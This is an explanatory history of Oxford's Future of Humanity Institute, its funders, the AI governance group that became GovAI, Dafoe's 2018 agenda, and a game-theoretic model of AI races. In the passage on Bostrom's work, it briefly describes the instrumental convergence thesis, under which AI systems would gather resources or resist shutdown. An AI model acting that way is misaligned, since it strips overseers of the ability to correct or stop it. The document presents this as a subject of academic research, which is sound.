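# Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI governance organizations that came out of it

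## What was the Future of Humanity Institute and who paid for it?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2005 until 16 April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics. They worked on what they called big-picture questions: how long humanity might last, what could end it, and how new technologies might affect it. From about 2011, they worked increasingly on artificial intelligence. An AI governance group inside FHI became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2021, and former staff have founded other organizations or taken jobs in AI companies, think tanks and government. In its closing statement, FHI claimed to have inspired "a vibrant ecosystem of organizations" that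 study the same questions. How far that is true of AI governance depends on what counts as a connection to FHI and on who funded the work.

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, norms and institutions that guide how people develop and use AI. Technical AI safety, which FHI also worked on, is the effort to make AI systems controllable. FHI came to both subjects through existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and its donors support work on existential risk, among other causes. The largest funder with ties to the movement is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It became an independent organization in 2017 and has made grants together with Good Ventures, a philanthropic organization founded in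 2011.

An organization can be linked to FHI in four ways. A spin-out, such as GovAI, was a unit of FHI before it became separate. A founder link means that at least one founder or founding director had held a post or formal affiliation at FHI before the organization began. A staff link means that former FHI people hold senior posts in an organization they did not found. A funding link means only that the organization shares a main funder with FHI, and the two may have no people in common. Anyone who treats these links as the same will credit FHI with creating organizations it had no part in. For example, RAND, the American research organization, is decades older than FHI, though its president in 2025, Jason Matheny, was an FHI alumnus, and Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million that year to spend at his discretion.

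### From three researchers to about forty

The institute's first funding came from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. According to the journalist Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom, then a young postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund research on the future there. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it went to FHI, enough to fund a few people for three years. FHI received the money through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which supports research across the university's faculties.

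The fullest account of what followed is by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher whom Bostrom hired at the beginning and who stayed to the end. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and it reads as the work of a man fond of the place. He is also frank about money and failures. In the early years, he writes, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first major project, on the ethics of using technology to enhance human abilities, ran on European Union money from 2006 to 2008. The staff published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, partly because they needed work that other academics would recognize, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

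Existential risk connected FHI's other work. Bostrom had set out the main argument in 2003, before FHI existed. The argument assumes that the value of the future is the sum of all the good lives in it, and that humanity could one day settle a large part of the universe. Each year of delay in settling it would then lose an enormous amount of possible value. But extinction would lose all of that value, while a delay would lose only a tiny fraction, so a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than a large gain in speed. The conclusion depends on adding up value across people who do not yet exist, which many philosophers won't do. Those who accept it have a reason to care about catastrophes that would otherwise seem too unlikely to plan for.

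FHI researchers then tried to work out where the danger came from. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to put an upper bound on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. The bound was low enough that Sandberg thinks most of the risk we face must be human-made. That directed attention to technology, and FHI had teams or projects on engineered pandemics, on whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a brain into software) and later on the moral status of digital minds. It also did some work on extraterrestrial life, since the absence of any sign of aliens might be a clue to how long civilizations survive.

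FHI turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. Much of the worry about AI rests on two ideas that he and his colleagues formalized in those years. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to do certain dangerous things, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its staff later came to think that a technical solution would not be enough if nobody could be relied on to use it, and AI governance became a main field alongside AI safety.

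In the years just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, besides interns, summer fellows and visitors. Two schemes that started in 2018 brought in younger people. The Research Scholars Programme gave early-career researchers two years at the institute, and the other scheme provided doctoral scholarships. Most people stayed only a short time, by design. Because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that perhaps 30% of the people it hired were offered an extension. This turnover would have given FHI many alumni for its size, whatever the merit of its ideas.

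### The money, period by period

Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20% to the insurer Amlin and 20% to private donors. The table lists the amounts behind those shares and the larger grants that followed.

| Years | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | First grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | Programme on future technology |
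| 2012–2014 | A private donor | £225,000 | Supplement to that programme |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance models |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Donations |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | Grants to FHI researchers |
| By 2017 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | £88,922 | A biosecurity appointment |
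| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | Reserves and junior staff |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434 | AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy, training |

The first five rows add up to about £4.4 million and match Sandberg's 60/20/20 split to within a few points. They leave out the European Union's money for the enhancement project and a $1.8 million grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also works on risks from AI. That grant falls within the period and is larger than all the private donations he lists. The Martin School's true share was therefore somewhat below 60%, but it was still the institute's main funder for most of the decade. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) dates the school's funding from 2005 to 2015, while the sums Sandberg lists run from 2006 to 2014.

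The insurer Amlin paid FHI to study whether it was dangerous for the whole insurance industry to rely on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, as banks had relied on shared models before the crash of 2007–8. FHI worked on the problem until 2015 and produced a scoring system for this sort of risk. It passed the research on to another Oxford group because the work was not a natural fit for FHI.

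Open Philanthropy first funded FHI in 2016, with the small grant that let it hire Piers Millett to lead its biosecurity work. The 2017 grant, which Sandberg puts at £1.6 million, was £1,620,452 (then $1,995,425), according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). The funder reported that FHI took in and spent about £1 million a year, and that most of its income came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. FHI was to put £1 million of the new grant into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, so that it could make job offers without waiting to hear about its next grant.

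Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts about FHI. Much of the institute's best work seemed to come from Bostrom, who gave his junior researchers little guidance, and the institute had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy". The lack of policy experience is notable because people now trace a policy field to FHI.

Sandberg and Oxford's announcement both put the 2018 award at £13.3 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years. The difference of about £130,000 may come from a later adjustment, since the funder revised its entry five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Open Philanthropy also lists $12,250,810, which is the amount it had committed by the last revision, or roughly £9 million to £10 million at the exchange rates of those years. The rest depended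 on FHI managing to hire. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* stated in 2018 that £6 million would come up front, with further funds contingent on hiring. The £13.3 million was therefore a maximum, and a large part of the grant went unspent after the faculty froze hiring in 2020.

Sandberg calls the money of these years "generous and unrestricted". That description fits the 2017 grant, but the 2018 award was for named purposes, the largest of which were the training programme for young researchers, the biosecurity team and the AI governance group. The award still changed the institute's scale. Its maximum value was about three times the total of the first five rows in the table, and it was the largest gift the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

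### Was it "EA-funded"?

Effective altruists were not the main funders of FHI in its first decade. Martin, its main backer, gave his money in 2005 and 2006, several years before there was much of a movement. Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher, met William MacAskill in 2009, and the charity they then started, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective causes, was one of the beginnings of effective altruism. Amlin was a company that funded FHI because it had a business problem. Some of the private donors may have been effective altruists, but Sandberg does not name them, and they account for only about a fifth of the income he divides up. Effective altruist funding could be dated to 2015 if the Future of Life Institute is counted as an EA funder, which is debatable. In early 2017, FHI's money still came mostly from academic grants.

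Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI totaling about $20.4 million, three-fifths of it from the 2018 award. The training programs that produced many of FHI's alumni relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's money. It made two of the later grants on the judgment of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. One gave £1,298,023 to the Research Scholars Programme. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records the other, $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020. Open Philanthropy gave another $3.1 million for early-career researchers in 2021.

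Influence ran at least as much from FHI to its funders as the other way. FHI's people and ideas were part of the effective altruism movement well before Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, became FHI's largest funder too. Sandberg says that effective altruists took their concern with existential risk and the far future from FHI, and that FHI learned from them to choose topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was describing FHI as having "a strong focus on effective altruism". Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 and 2018 grants for Open Philanthropy, had co-written an FHI report with Bostrom, Ord and others in 2014.

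### Sharing a building

FHI spent its first fifteen years or so in Littlegate House, a cramped office block in the middle of Oxford. Its first neighbour there was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had more or less incubated it. FHI later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. In its profile on Idealist, a listings site for non-profits, FHI wrote that the two shared an office and ran the Global Priorities Project together "to translate our research into impact". The project studied how governments should set priorities and deal with unprecedented technological risks.

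In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, a former school building. The university leased about half of it, for FHI and for the Global Priorities Institute, another unit of the philosophy faculty, and CEA leased the other half, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*. GovAI had desks there too for a time, as did Our World in Data, a research and data publisher, as the post *Trajan House current goals and updates* recalls. Sandberg writes that the lunch room was meant to make people from different organizations run into each other. They were not quite on equal terms: Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, reports that the building had a nap room which university employees, FHI's included, were not allowed to use. (His article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that also takes money from Open Philanthropy.)

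Open Philanthropy also helped pay for office space, recommending $776,271 to the university and CEA for the new shared office. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* records another £1.5 million in December 2022 for the space FHI shared with other groups working on the long-term future. The money went to Effective Ventures, the charity that ran the building, and Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "growing and empowering the EA community".

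## How did an AI governance group form inside the institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held its first conference on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011, and the published schedule included almost nothing on politics. The first day covered the unity of consciousness, the second unusual concepts of intelligence, and the third the future of AI. Bostrom spoke on how to control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded AI company DeepMind, spoke on using neuroscience to build a general AI. Another speaker was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an American research group on AI risk that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On the last day, people who had read about 125 pages of Bostrom's draft book met to discuss it.

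FHI held a second conference, on impacts and risks, in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a person. Most of the 150 or so people at the AGI meeting also came to FHI's event, according to *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller 2014). FHI received 39 submissions and accepted 11. The papers that later appeared in a journal were about predicting AI, building ethics into machines and the moral status of emulated brains. Going by Müller's summaries, none was about what governments or companies should do. Müller, who organized the event with Bostrom, worried that such work could "look more like theological speculation than like science".

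Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. It was mostly about controlling AI, but it also asked what would happen if one project got a decisive lead, or if several succeeded at about the same time. These questions about power between groups of people became central to the field. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who would lead FHI's governance work, later wrote a research agenda, *AI Governance* (2018), which recommended four of the book's chapters to newcomers as an overview.

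*Superintelligence* also helped to bring in money. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) about £1 million for a joint centre on AI policy. Musk and Open Philanthropy provided the money, so Open Philanthropy was already supporting FHI indirectly a year before its first direct grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked FHI's growth to the book, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. The university had an interest in crediting its own author, but Sandberg also dates the rise in FHI's funding to the book's success. FHI researchers had already written a paper on AI races in 2013, so the book contributed to the governance group mainly by attracting donors.

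Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a former FHI administrator who had become CSER's founding executive director. In the proposal, posted on the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* page, the applicants planned to design and test policies for a technology that did not yet exist. They argued that policy on nuclear fission had come after the technology, and that the world had run catastrophic risks as a result. They also argued that work on safety strategies for superintelligence had to start early because the strategies might take decades to put in place.

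The Strategic AI Research Centre's first output included both policy and technical work. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should publish their work openly, a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. There were also workshops on the control problem and on responsible development. MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) reported that Cambridge and three partner universities, including Oxford, also launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in December 2015, with $15 million over ten years. That was ten times the Strategic AI Research Centre's grant. The proposal had come from Cambridge, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

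### A political scientist from Yale

In 2016 Dafoe, an assistant professor at Yale who studied war and peace between great powers, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group there with help from Carrick Flynn at FHI. Flynn had a Yale law degree and had first come to FHI as a volunteer, offering to do the lowliest office jobs. Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. The money was to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and relocation while he did part of the work at FHI.

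In a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, Dafoe explained how his focus shifted from war to AI. He said that most wars are fairly small but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so someone who wants to reduce the harm from war should study the largest wars, even though they are rare. He then applied the same reasoning to human extinction and counted the people who would never be born as part of the harm. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2003.

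Dafoe also gave a reason why AI safety needed political scientists. He offered the plausible conjecture that making an AI system safe is fairly easy if its developers have time to test it, and almost impossible if they don't. In that case, safety depends heavily on whether developers take the time, and a developer that fears losing to a rival may not. Races matter much less if safety is easy even in a hurry, and slowing them won't be enough if safety is very hard even with plenty of time.

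FHI launched its Governance of AI Program in 2017, with Dafoe and Bostrom as co-directors. The program eventually became the largest team at the institute.

Anyone who looks up when the group began will find several answers, because it changed its name and its home more than once.

| Year | What began | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Strategic AI Research Centre | Oxford and Cambridge |
| 2016 | Global Politics of AI Research Group | Yale |
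| 2017 | Governance of AI Program | FHI |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI | FHI |
| 2021 | GovAI as an independent non-profit | Outside the university |

GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year and treats the Yale group and the Oxford program as predecessors. Sandberg begins GovAI's history in 2017, when Dafoe came to establish the Oxford program. Kumar traces that program back to the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Kumar dates to 2015 and Sandberg to 2016. Both dates are reasonable, since the grant came in July 2015 and the centre was still hiring its first research fellows that December.

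The names also overlap. Kumar uses "GovAI" for the 2017 program. Dafoe's August 2018 agenda has the Centre for the Governance of AI on its title page and the Governance of AI Program in a footnote. The 2018 change seems to have been mostly a change of name, since Dafoe led the group before and after.

Dafoe moved from Yale to Oxford gradually. OxTalks, Oxford's events listing, still gave his affiliation as Yale in October 2017 and as Oxford a year later, in its *AI Governance* entry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* page places his Yale professorship "before 2016", which is too early, or at least oversimplifies the move.

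The Yale group is better described as a joint venture with FHI than as a rival origin of AI governance research. It is the first research group that GovAI counts among its predecessors, and Open Philanthropy funded it through Yale. Its founder, Dafoe, brought training in international relations, a subject in which FHI had little experience. But an FHI employee helped set the group up, and Dafoe was already writing a paper with Bostrom on what a good outcome from AI would look like. The funding also assumed from the start that Dafoe would work partly in Oxford. FHI supplied the research problem, some of the staff and a permanent home.

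### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe finished a first draft of his agenda in July 2017 and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He described the AI governance problem as working out which global rules and institutions would give people the best chance of building and using advanced AI well. He asked readers to imagine a leading AI lab that sees a chance of a breakthrough. With a big push, the lab could have superhuman abilities in 6 to 24 months, perhaps in hacking, persuasion or military strategy, but nobody knows which abilities will come first or how to make them safe. Dafoe asked what the lab should do and what governments should already have agreed on by then.

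Dafoe worried about four kinds of catastrophe. AI could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow, through surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons. It could tempt a great power to start a preventive war, or make a crisis move faster than people could manage. Someone could build a superhuman system whose goals conflict with human values. Even without these disasters, competition could force everyone to keep giving up what they value to avoid falling behind. He saw all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, so he expected markets and individual governments to neglect them.

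The agenda divides research into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to the problem of building a new city:

- **Technical landscape:** what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe. For a city, this is the price and strength of steel.
- **AI politics:** what companies, governments, researchers and the public want, and how their rivalry could hurt them all. A city has developers, residents and businesses who want different things.
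- **Ideal governance:** which values and institutions people would choose if they could cooperate. This is the master plan for the city.

Dafoe was already using much the same division before he moved to Oxford, as a talk abstract in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* shows. (CISAC is a centre for international security at Stanford.)

He refused to rank the questions. He wrote that researchers should choose ones that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own skills and interests. Effective altruists choose causes in much the same way, and he said he was writing for people who prioritized extreme stakes, many of whom were effective altruists. He did not claim that extreme outcomes were likely, but he gave several reasons for concentrating on them, including that markets were less likely to deal with them and that preparing for them was often more urgent.

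The first question in the agenda is whether AI progress could be sudden and broad, with many abilities arriving at nearly the same time. Dafoe put it first because, if the answer were yes, there would be little point in much of the rest, such as working out which abilities will come first or planning for each of them.

A bottleneck could lead to a sudden jump in performance. Suppose that progress depends on three inputs, say computing power, data and algorithms, and that the weakest one limits overall performance. If computing power and data are plentiful but algorithms are poor, there is little progress for years. Then someone finds a better algorithm, and performance jumps to the level that the other two inputs already allowed. Among political questions, Dafoe thought the most important might be about international security, such as what would start an AI race and how countries could get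 out of one.

The agenda contained many questions and few recommendations. Jade Leung, a researcher in the group, told Kumar that there was too much uncertainty for the group to have robust near-term policy proposals yet. Her account fits Open Philanthropy's earlier doubts about FHI's policy experience. By 2019, Dafoe's slides, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted, had a fourth heading, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action. *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, also begins by mapping the technical landscape.

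### A model of an AI race

FHI's best-known work on races is older than its governance program. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a small mathematical model to ask how much safety competing teams would give up in order to win. (A journal published the paper in 2016, so the date varies.)

In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

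Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*. Now one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*.
2. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse/µ*.
3. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk *ε* of disaster. That costs it *ε/n*.

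The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s = µ/(en)*. If that is more than 1, they choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

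Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to a few cases, all with enmity set to 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 15% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 30% |

The last column is the safest because skill counts for more there, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Surprisingly, risk in this model is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take more risk to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

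Armstrong and colleagues concluded from this that rivals should merge or build trust, and that researchers should favour kinds of AI where cutting corners brings little advantage. They thought keeping capabilities secret might also help, but admitted that secrecy could damage the trust that an agreement needs.

The numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes that every team has the same enmity, that safety always slows a team down, and that a single contest settles everything. Real developers can watch each other for years, and their customers and governments can punish them for accidents. Ord, also at FHI, had an early draft by 2016 suggesting that rational players might have strong incentives to avoid such a race. Both results can be right, because teams that would race each other into danger have good reason to negotiate first. Armstrong and colleagues mention such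 agreements too. Their success then depends on whether each side can check that the other is keeping its word. Dafoe's agenda cites the model and has a section on race dynamics, followed by one on how to avoid or end a race.

### Surveys, misuse, China and windfall profits

Dafoe's case for urgency rested partly on surveys, which FHI had been running since its first AI conference. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 responses from that conference, about 41% of the participants. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050, according to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, though people who attend a conference on machine intelligence are not a neutral sample. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They also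 gave human-level AI a 50% chance by about 2050, and they expected superintelligence within another 30 years.

The survey that people still cite most is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, including Dafoe. They asked AI researchers when machines would be better than all humans at every task. In Dafoe's summary, the median respondent gave this about a 10% chance within ten years and 25% within twenty. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%.

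The researchers disagreed widely, and many thought it quite possible that such machines would not exist a century later. Dafoe warned that the researchers weren't experts in forecasting and that nobody knew how well calibrated their probabilities were. The survey is better evidence of what people in the field believed than of when such machines would be built. It let Dafoe say that concern about extinction was not confined to philosophers in Oxford. In follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023, researchers expected the machines sooner.

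FHI mostly studied accidents, but it turned to deliberate misuse with a workshop in 2017. The resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), covers how people might use AI to do harm and how others could forecast, prevent or limit that harm. Miles Brundage of FHI, who had also written a paper for the 2012 conference, led the work with Shahar Avin of CSER.

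The 26 authors included people from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and a security company, as well as Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy, one of FHI's main funders. The list shows that by early 2018 FHI could bring together a network much larger than its own staff. Sandberg calls the report influential. Several of its authors later moved into senior jobs at AI companies and think tanks.

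In March 2018 the group published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which compared the Chinese government's AI strategy with the country's capabilities. Sandberg credits Ding with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between China and the United States. This mattered to the group because it worried about AI races, and a government that overestimates its rival may speed up unnecessarily. The report also required knowledge of China, not just general arguments about superintelligence. The group continued to research Chinese AI strategy.

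*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a policy under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. It defined a windfall as profits that a company could earn only through a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to people harmed by the same technology. The paper also compared the idea with existing corporate philanthropy and examined whether the law would allow it.

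The timing is clever because a company that signs before anyone knows who will win will probably never earn such profits, and so gives up very little. If it does win, however, it will have a strong reason to escape the promise, and perhaps the power to do so. The clause could also make a race less dangerous, but only if rivals believe the promise. In terms of the 2013 model, losing to a rival that will share its winnings is less bad, so enmity falls and teams take more care. O'Keefe and colleagues did not offer the clause as a complete solution and said they wanted to start a debate. *Democratising AI* (2023) later treated it as a middle way to spread AI profits, for cases where taxes might not be enough.

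## Why did the group leave Oxford in 2021 and the institute close in 2024?

In 2021 Allan Dafoe, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. GovAI announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the University of Oxford would not let him hold both posts. GovAI could remain part of Oxford only if he held both, so the group decided to become an independent non-profit.

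Three years later, Anders Sandberg gave a different reason in his history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), writing that the group left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the administration of the Faculty of Philosophy had imposed.

Both accounts can be true, and GovAI's announcement contains a milder version of Sandberg's. The group had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because it would involve much less administration. Most of its members also worked elsewhere by then, at other universities, companies and think tanks. The job offer explains why the group left in 2021, and the administration may explain why it preferred leaving to finding a new director. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe, wrote in the centre's annual report for 2021 that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. The faculty had frozen both at FHI the year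 before the group left, though GovAI's announcement did not mention the freeze.

The accounts differ more on who was responsible. GovAI did not complain, writing only that the university had ruled out a dual appointment. It had reason to be tactful because five FHI people, including Garfinkel and Toby Ord, still needed the university's approval to work with the new organization. Sandberg, writing as FHI closed, could be blunter. Neither explains why GovAI could not have stayed at Oxford under someone else. Garfinkel was an obvious candidate, and he still held an FHI research post when he took over. The group would probably have wanted to leave before long anyway, but its public statements from the time don't settle the question.

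### Setting up outside the university

After leaving Oxford, GovAI at first operated through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money and employs staff for a project without its own legal status. GovAI called the sponsorship temporary when it relaunched.

After leaving the university, GovAI worked in the same building as FHI and CEA, and it shared people with FHI. FHI still had an AI governance team, which Garfinkel headed while he was also GovAI's acting director. The other four FHI people in the original announcement also found places at GovAI. Alexis Carlier became head of strategy, Anne le Roux ran operations, Toby Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow, and Ord sat on the advisory board. Garfinkel gives much of the credit for the move, which took several months, to Carlier, le Roux and Markus Anderljung,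 the head of policy.

GovAI's first advisory board consisted of Ord, Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who had co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. GovAI also listed 18 affiliates, including Miles Brundage, Jeffrey Ding and Cullen O'Keefe, who had led or written the group's best-known reports at FHI. The group therefore kept its ties to its authors after the move, even though many of them had jobs elsewhere.

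GovAI raised $3.8 million (about £2.8 million at the time) for the coming years, nearly three times FHI's annual spending in early 2017. Garfinkel thanked Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn (through the Survival and Flourishing Fund), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous donor. Open Philanthropy had also been FHI's largest funder, so GovAI did not need an entirely new set of backers when it left Oxford.

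GovAI at first published the anonymous donor's name because the grant letter left out the donor's wish for privacy. It removed the name after a reader asked about the donor. GovAI told the reader that the donor was a non-profit with funding from outside the AI industry, but outsiders cannot check this independently.

### A DeepMind employee as co-leader

The same reader, who posts as ofer, had already raised a more serious problem. GovAI first announced that Dafoe would continue to co-lead the centre after he joined DeepMind. In response, ofer pointed out that regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price, and that GovAI's research agenda included the question of what tools a government could use to control such companies. The reader asked whether GovAI would still study regulation, and how a co-leader from DeepMind would affect what it did or avoided doing.

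In the original comment, ofer also claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to try to maximize its share price. After looking into this, ofer withdrew the claim but kept the objection. Keeping it was reasonable, because people can favour their employer without a legal duty to do so.

A member of GovAI's staff replied that the centre would go on studying regulation but had not decided how to manage conflicts of interest. It was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and Dafoe would have a co-leader. Anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions, such as those about publishing a ranking of how responsible the AI labs were. The staff member added that most people who worked with GovAI would have jobs elsewhere and that GovAI would not manage them closely.

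GovAI later stated in a policy on its website that its money came from philanthropic organizations, that it did not currently accept funding from private companies, and that it would refuse donations that might compromise its independence or accuracy. ofer welcomed this but wanted a permanent rule against company money, because even the hope of a future grant can influence researchers. ofer also suggested that funding from outside effective altruism should perhaps need every board member's approval. Effective altruist funders would not face the same check, although they may also have strong opinions about AI policy.

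GovAI's answer dealt with only part of the problem. Staying out of a decision works when everyone can see the decision coming, as with a ranking of labs, but it does little about research that nobody proposes because it would be awkward for a colleague's employer. The staff member also described GovAI's earlier policy work as cautious, and said it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. A centre that wanted to avoid offending AI companies might have a similar record, but Dafoe's job at DeepMind can't have been the cause, because GovAI built up most of that record before he went there.

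By the relaunch, Dafoe had a smaller role. As president, he advised the organization and worked on research projects, while Garfinkel led it. GovAI did not say whether the criticism was related to the change. In April 2026 GovAI listed Dafoe among its affiliates and gave his main job as senior director of frontier strategy and governance at Google DeepMind. An undated page from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists him as a visiting fellow and a GovAI board member. Oxford was evidently willing to have some formal tie with a DeepMind employee, though a visiting fellowship is a much smaller commitment than running a research centre.

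### How the institute shrank

FHI had lost its largest team when it could not easily hire replacements. FHI's closing statement dates the freeze on hiring and fundraising to 2020 and attributes it to the Faculty of Philosophy. Ough, who interviewed many former staff, writes that the university imposed the hiring freeze in late 2020. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions. The freeze began in the first year of the pandemic, but neither Ough nor Sandberg treats it as a response to the pandemic.

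A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because most of its staff were on short contracts. Without replacements, it would lose most of its researchers within about three years even if Oxford dismissed nobody. By June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level. Sandberg particularly regrets the loss of the junior researchers, many of whom went on to do well elsewhere.

Sandberg writes that a large part of the £13.3 million award from 2018 remained unspent, first because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then because of the hiring freeze. He doesn't say how much. Part of the award had always depended on hiring, so "unspent" may include money that Open Philanthropy never paid out. The unspent money is not separate evidence that the faculty was hostile, since a hiring freeze would have held up a grant for salaries whatever the reason for the freeze.

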